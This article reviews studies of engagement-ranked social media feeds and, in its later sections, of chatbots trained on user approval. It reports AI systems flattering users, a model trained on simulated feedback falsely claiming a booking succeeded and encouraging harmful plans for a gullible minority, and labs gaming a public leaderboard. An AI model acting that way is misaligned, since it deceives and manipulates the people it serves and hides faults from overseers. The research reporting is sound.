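If these scores followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the engagement selection would be angrier than a random chronological one about 63% of the time. With no difference between the selections, the figure would be 50%.

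Overall, users wanted to see the engagement ranking's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, and those tweets made them happier as well as angrier. But users preferred the chronological selection of political tweets, and by a larger margin, so the engagement ranking's small overall lead presumably comes from its non-political tweets. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking, so time spent can rise even when users like the political content less.

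The study captured feeds at only a few moments, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The ranking had also already influenced whom people chose to follow, so the chronological feed isn't a neutral baseline. Still, the study is good evidence that Twitter's ranking selected more divisive posts than users wanted.

### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a person rated as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with the engagement selection, these tweets were less angry and less partisan, and they made readers happier.

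But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those under the engagement ranking. A liberal user might find such a feed more pleasant simply because its insults are aimed only at conservatives.

Many tweets had the same score because there were only three possible answers, and the researchers had broken these ties at random. When they instead ranked the less hostile of the tied tweets higher, the feed became much less hostile without showing more tweets from the user's own side. They had only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had selected. A platform could choose from thousands and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

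### Followed accounts and replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compares the values in the feeds X ranks for its users with the values those users say are important to them. The researchers collected feeds from 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature.

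Posts from accounts that users followed reflected the users' values fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that the ranking amplified correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans). In a second study, the correlation was slightly positive for Republicans and still clearly negative for Democrats. Participants noticed little of this, and on average thought the ranking suited their values better than it did.

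Replies may partly explain the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the posts they replied to matched much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. Since Twitter's 2023 formula weighted replies heavily, a user who argues with posts she dislikes may see more such posts.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. Replies were 6.8% of engagement events, and the researchers labelled only 961 events from 149 people, so the finding may rest on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that an experiment still has to test whether replies cause the mismatch.

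### Switching the algorithm off and on

To learn whether ranking changes people, researchers have to change their feeds and measure people afterwards. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues ran a large experiment with Meta's cooperation (published in *Science* in 2023). They replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and engaged less with the platforms. But the researchers found no significant effect on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other) between two weeks and three months after the change.

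Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that turning an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. In summer 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two for about seven weeks. The experiment tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 24% who had previously used the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the rest.

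Switching from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved people's views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. The group that switched it off was three times as large as the group that switched it on, so the researchers would probably have detected an opposite shift of the same size.

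The researchers think that whom people followed explains the result. The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many posts by news organisations. People who switched to it started following more conservative activists, and those accounts would have remained in their feeds if they had switched back. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

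The shift towards conservative views isn't clear evidence about engagement ranking in general. The researchers tested X's whole algorithm, including the posts it adds from accounts users don't follow and any choices its owner made about political content. A platform with different users or a different owner might shift opinion the other way, or not at all.

### Moving hostile posts

Reordering specific posts within a ranked feed is a more precise test. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that did this with 1,256 X users in summer 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of what participants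 normally saw.

A browser extension left participants' feeds unchanged for three days, then reordered some of them for a week. In one group, it moved hostile posts so far down that people saw 91% fewer of them than the control group did. In another, it added hostile posts, so people saw 23% more. The day after the experiment ended, participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

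The group that saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party than its control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the effect could be close to zero. The group that saw more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of growth in polarisation among Americans, but both are small on a 100-point scale.

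Seventy-four percent of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Oddly, though, increasing people's exposure by 23% had about as much effect as reducing it by 91%. The margins of error are wide, so the true effects may differ considerably.

The preprint reports no significant effect on engagement. According to ScienceBlog's account of the published study, people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but they engaged with a slightly higher share of what they saw.

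### Why the results differ

The three platform experiments seem to disagree about polarisation, but they made very different changes.

| Study | Change to the feed | Time | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off | Up to 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved | 7 days | About 2 degrees |

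A chronological feed still contains hostile posts from accounts the user follows. In Gauthier and colleagues' data, political posts made up 47% of the chronological feed and 50% of the ranked one. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one may therefore reduce the political hostility a user sees only slightly, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed most of it.

The timing of the questions also matters. Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading a tweet. Piccardi and colleagues asked during the week and again the day after it ended. When asked within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported being about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, but the survey after the experiment found no significant effect on emotions. Hostile posts can upset readers briefly, but repeated exposure may not have a lasting effect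 on their emotions.

Gauthier and colleagues found an effect on views of current events but none on partisanship or polarisation. This may be because long-held opinions are harder to change. Most people have supported or disliked a party for years, but may not have a settled opinion about a recent criminal investigation or a foreign leader.

They also couldn't rule out a very small effect on polarisation after seven weeks, although their results do exclude a large one. The 95% interval calculated from their published estimate for switching the algorithm on is about −0.04 to +0.03 standard deviations for their combined measure of partisanship and polarisation.

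Whether engagement ranking has a lasting effect on polarisation is therefore still disputed. The evidence that it harms wellbeing is even weaker, because Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect. They mention an experiment in which people who left Facebook in 2018 became less polarised, but this tested the effect of using the platform rather than the effect of how it orders posts.

None of these experiments measured how ranking might change what people post, because they changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else kept posting as before. If a platform changed the ranking for all its users, politicians and journalists might write different posts, and the effects could be larger or smaller than any of these studies found.

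### Training on survey answers

The usual proposal for improving a feed is to keep the engagement data and add information about what users value. Many platforms ask some users about individual posts, for example "How interested are you in this post?" The answers reflect what users value more accurately than clicks do, but there are far fewer of them. If a platform with 2.5 billion post views a day attaches a question to one view in 10,000, and 5% of people respond, it gets 12,500 answers a day.

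Most posts will never have a survey answer, so the platform trains a model to predict one. Each training example pairs a survey answer with data about the user and the post, such as the estimated chance that the user will like or reply to it. The model may learn that someone who likes a post usually wants more like it, while someone who writes an angry reply doesn't. It can then estimate the chance of a "yes" for every candidate post, and the ranking formula can weight this estimate alongside its other predictions.

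With X's August 2026 weights, the friend's holiday photo in the earlier example scored 0.10 and the provocative political remark scored 0.21. Suppose the survey model predicts a 70% chance that the user wants to see posts like the photo and a 30% chance that they want to see posts like the remark. If this prediction has a weight of 0.3, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.31 and the remark scores 0.21 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.30, so the photo ranks first.

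This is similar to fine-tuning a language model. The system has already learned much about users and posts from engagement data, so it needs the survey answers only to learn which predictions indicate real value. A small set of answers can be enough if the people who respond are representative.

The users who answer a platform's survey may not be representative of all its users. Suppose 40% of users want more of some kind of post, but they are three times as likely as the rest to answer a survey asking about it. About 67% of the answers will then be "yes". The platform can partly correct for this by giving more weight to answers from groups that rarely respond.

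### Effects on retention and satisfaction

Platforms judge a ranking largely by long-run retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. Tom Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently have substantially higher retention than users with chronological feeds. Any replacement for engagement ranking therefore has to compete with a method that retains users well.

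Survey answers may improve retention further. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with 18 experts, including people from seven major platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, the experts agreed that many platforms already use models of survey answers in their rankings, that this can increase retention, and that the answers usually correlate with platforms' measures of harmful content.

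This is useful testimony from people who have seen the internal tests, but it doesn't show how large the gains are or how often the method fails. Cunningham and colleagues also list serious obstacles, including too little data and poor data quality. Surveys still play only a minor role in most feeds. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, describes their use in recommendations as "far from pervasive".

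The effect on satisfaction is less certain. Milli and colleagues' simulated feed contained the tweets users said they wanted, so they were bound to rate it highly. To find out whether people would still be more satisfied after a month, a platform would have to show them such a feed and ask.

### Agreement across groups and user controls

Users' survey answers show what they want to see, which sometimes includes attacks on the other side. Bridging-based ranking is designed to avoid promoting such attacks by favouring posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose that 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 50% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of another. If the two parties are equally large, both posts have 45% approval. Ranking posts by the lower of the two parties' approval rates places the second post (40%) above the first (10%).

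Some platforms already use a version of this. KGI reports that Sparkable, a small non-profit network, favours posts rated highly by users who have disagreed on other topics. The method needs enough ratings from each group, which are hard to get for a post only minutes old. It may also penalise accurate posts that are unpopular with one side.

Users can also tell the system directly what they want, for example by clicking "Show less". Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users often struggled to get the recommendations they wanted even with these controls. Few people use the controls, so this feedback provides little training data. People more commonly choose which accounts to follow, and Epstein and colleagues' results suggest that these choices reflect people's values better than the ranking does.

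### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) report the largest independent test of alternatives to engagement ranking in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. A browser extension applied the algorithms to people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 US election. The final sample was 9,386 people, including a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

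| Ranking | Change to the feed | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up compassionate, curious or reasoned posts | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that should appeal to both parties | Not significant |
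| Add News | Adds posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees. This is better evidence of a lasting effect than Piccardi and colleagues' one-week experiment, but the effect is tiny. If polarisation scores followed a bell curve, a random person with a changed feed would be less polarised than a random person in the control group only about 50.8% of the time.

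The polarisation result could also be partly due to chance, because the researchers tested ten main outcomes and this one only just met the usual standard for significance. However, all five estimates pointed in the same direction. They found no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy between the parties or support for political violence. Adding news didn't improve people's knowledge of the news either.

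The five results don't show which kind of ranking is best. Diverse Approval, the ranking most directly based on agreement between the parties, had no significant effect, but it used a language model's predictions of what each party would like, not real ratings from both sides. Moving hostile posts down may have helped, but the two Uprank Bridging rankings did not differ significantly.

The changes had little effect on how long people used the platforms. Active time fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may be able to reduce polarisation without losing engagement. That is plausible for X, though the study can't show how long-run retention or advertising revenue would change.

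Users didn't seem to like the new feeds more. On a four-question index of recent experiences on social media, users with changed feeds scored 0.038 SD worse than the control group. The gap was largest for Add News, which also reduced polarisation, and for Challenging Stereotypes. This may be because some of the added news was upsetting, or because these rankings displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

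The experiment may understate what a platform could achieve, because it changed only desktop feeds and people scroll mostly on phones. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed and writers adapted to it. But some writers might only make their posts sound compassionate or balanced to get a larger audience.

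## Chatbots trained on user approval

Chatbot users produce much the same signals as people on a social network. They click thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, choose between two answers shown side by side, and either come back the next day or don't. Developers can train on these signals or use them to decide which version of a chatbot to release.

### How users differ from paid annotators

Reward models normally learn from comparisons, but a thumbs-up rates only one answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) doesn't need comparisons. It trains the chatbot directly on single answers, making those with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely. Return visits are harder to train on because they may depend on weeks of conversations, but a company can easily compare how often people return to two finished versions. Choosing the version with more return visits is a slow form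 of best-of-n sampling, with return visits as the score.

These labels are plentiful, as on social networks. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If one in a hundred rated a single answer, OpenAI would get 5 million free labels a week. Forty contractors each rating 60 answers an hour would need about a year of full-time work to produce as many. But OpenAI can train its contractors and check their work, while it can't make users follow guidelines or look up facts.

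Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a chatbot trained on annotators' ratings usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A chatbot trained on user feedback has plenty of information about the user, from the conversation and any stored memories, and can learn what works on that kind of person.

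Users also often judge answers about themselves. A user who describes a quarrel with his sister would probably like the chatbot to take his side, while an annotator who reads the same account has little reason to favour him.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users. The update also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI admits in its second account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

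OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

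Giving user feedback more weight can make training favour flattering answers over frank ones. Suppose the primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has 20% of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68, even though the scores from each reward are unchanged.

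The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage patterns with those for the old version. These users seemed to like it, but this was weak reassurance because a test that counts thumbs-up clicks is unlikely to detect a fault that comes from training on them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

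On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before a conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The company then promised to add sycophancy tests, take hands-on testing more seriously, and block releases over bad behaviour even when user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using feedback.

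OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and reports no comparison with the same model trained without thumbs data. It's also unclear how new the practice was. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, understood that OpenAI had never before used thumbs data as an additional reward, and he called doing so risky. But in its first account, OpenAI described thumbs data as a normal part of how it teaches its models.

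### Where sycophancy comes from

Paid annotators can reward agreement too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) studied 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowd workers. GPT-4 described each pair of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features predicted the workers' choices correctly 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

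Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. But the bias is systematic, so collecting more comparisons won't remove it. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

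"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested five chatbots and found that all were sycophantic to some degree. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer.

Human approval can't be the only cause, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, from pretrained models to finished chatbots. They argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted only how often a model changed its answer. This mixes up how strongly the user's claim affects the model with how sure the model was to begin with. The researchers therefore measured the model's initial lead for its own answer over the suggested one:

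lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

The "push" of a claim is how much it reduces this lead. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and the suggested answer 10%, a lead of 2.1. Another gives them 50% and 25%, a lead of 0.7. A claim with a push of 1 switches only the second model to the suggested answer, although both models respond to the claim equally strongly.

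Measured this way, every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with later training abandoned correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. These included versions fine-tuned on demonstrations but not yet trained on preferences, so demonstrations alone seem to be enough to teach a model to back down. A developer who stopped using thumbs data would therefore still see some sycophancy. The tests used multiple-choice questions and fairly old models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ in the largest current systems.

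### Manipulating a few users

Williams and colleagues tested the effects of further training a chatbot on user approval. They used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Users rated it poorly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, it learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when users wanted support for such plans.

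The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users willing to reward harmful advice. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Average ratings would barely show such a change. If approval among the 2% rose from 50% to 90%, overall approval would rise by only 0.8 percentage points, which a company could easily mistake for a small improvement.

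Adding safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot then switched from lying to discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

The simulated users were crude, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones contained hints that they were gullible, though the effect persisted without such obvious hints. The experiment is good evidence that approval training can produce targeted manipulation, but we can't infer from it how often commercial chatbots do this. Testing this on real people would be unethical for most of these tasks.

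### What flattering answers do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots that take the user's side in personal matters. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, between March and August 2025. When asked for general advice, the models endorsed the user's actions far more often than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions. Most answers took no clear position, and these rates exclude them.

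The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. This is weaker evidence of flattery than it seems because, according to the study's 2025 preprint, the models had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would have favoured the writer about half the time. To tell flattery from poor judgment, we would also need the models' verdicts on posts whose writers were in the right.

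The experiments with people are more informative. In one, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI answer that either supported or criticised them. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. GPT-4o had hidden instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the AI took their side.

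| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the AI's answer | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

People therefore preferred the AI that made them less willing to repair their relationships, and often described it as objective or fair. In a further experiment, whether participants were told that a person or an AI had written the answer did not significantly change its effect on their judgment, although they trusted the AI less.

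Some of this preference may be dislike of the comparison chatbot, which disapproved of everyone. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. The study also measured intentions immediately after one conversation, not whether people later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

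### Voting on Chatbot Arena

Public votes can also influence which chatbot a company releases. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the Arena leaderboard, which puzzled people who had found it worse than lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users. Surge AI complains that the Arena version answered a simple question with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

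Surge also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One winning answer said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9 × 13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. Surge judged the votes itself, and it sells annotation services that compete with them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions can choose to publish only the best score, which may be partly luck. When the researchers entered the same model twice, it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with margins of error of about 20 points. If 27 identical copies had similar margins, the best would be expected to score about 20 points too high.

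Arena replied that the effect of luck disappears as new votes come in, and estimated the advantage at only 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also dismissed a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. Arena seems right on both points. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

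If voters really prefer one version of a model, new votes won't remove its advantage. Arena says that helping developers find their best models is good, but this is true only if the votes measure quality. The programmer Simon Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of certain lengths tend to do better. Private testing therefore also helps a company find the version with the most popular formatting.

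Access to Arena's data is another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning set from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not apply to human votes. But the training helped little on other tasks, which suggests that the model had mainly adapted to Arena's kind of prompt. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

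Arena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company tests more than 10 versions at once, Arena will also label the released model's score "provisional" until the model has 2,000 new votes. The site separately offers style-controlled scores, which give a model less credit for wins predicted by differences in length and formatting. This should reduce the advantage of bullet points, but it can't correct for a short, plain answer that wins by agreeing with a mistaken voter.

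### Sycophancy in current models

Anthropic published newer figures in 2026 in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quotes. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The criteria were whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the data come from real conversations, and the high rates are for subjects where users are unlikely to find a clear factual error.

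We can't compare the 9% with Cheng and colleagues' figures to see whether chatbots have improved, because the two studies counted different things. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identify five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticise the field for not asking people which answers they perceive as sycophantic. A classifier may label an answer as flattery when a user would consider it tactful.

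### Making better use of feedback

User feedback is still too useful to discard. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also often know things an annotator can't, such as whether a program ran on their computer, and they bring problems that developers didn't anticipate. OpenAI says people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that it hadn't made this a main focus of its safety work.

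A developer could use thumbs-down ratings to choose which conversations to examine, then have qualified annotators work out what went wrong and write better answers. It could also check answers for accuracy first and use user ratings only to choose between those that pass, so that training wouldn't reward a popular falsehood that the check caught. For personal advice, where there may be no correct answer, the developer could ask a sample of users a month later whether the advice had helped. Their answers could still mislead, because a user who never apologised to his sister may be satisfied with a chatbot that told him he didn't need to.

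It isn't publicly known whether the largest laboratories train their chatbots to bring people back. The method exists, as Williams and colleagues cite work from 2023 on optimising chatbots for engagement. OpenAI says it considers usage patterns, which may include return visits, when testing new versions, but it doesn't say in either of its accounts whether retention is a training reward. Cheng and colleagues think training for immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more sycophantic, but they have no internal company data to show it. Retention still shapes a chatbot if the company chooses between versions by how often people return, even if it isn't part of the training reward.
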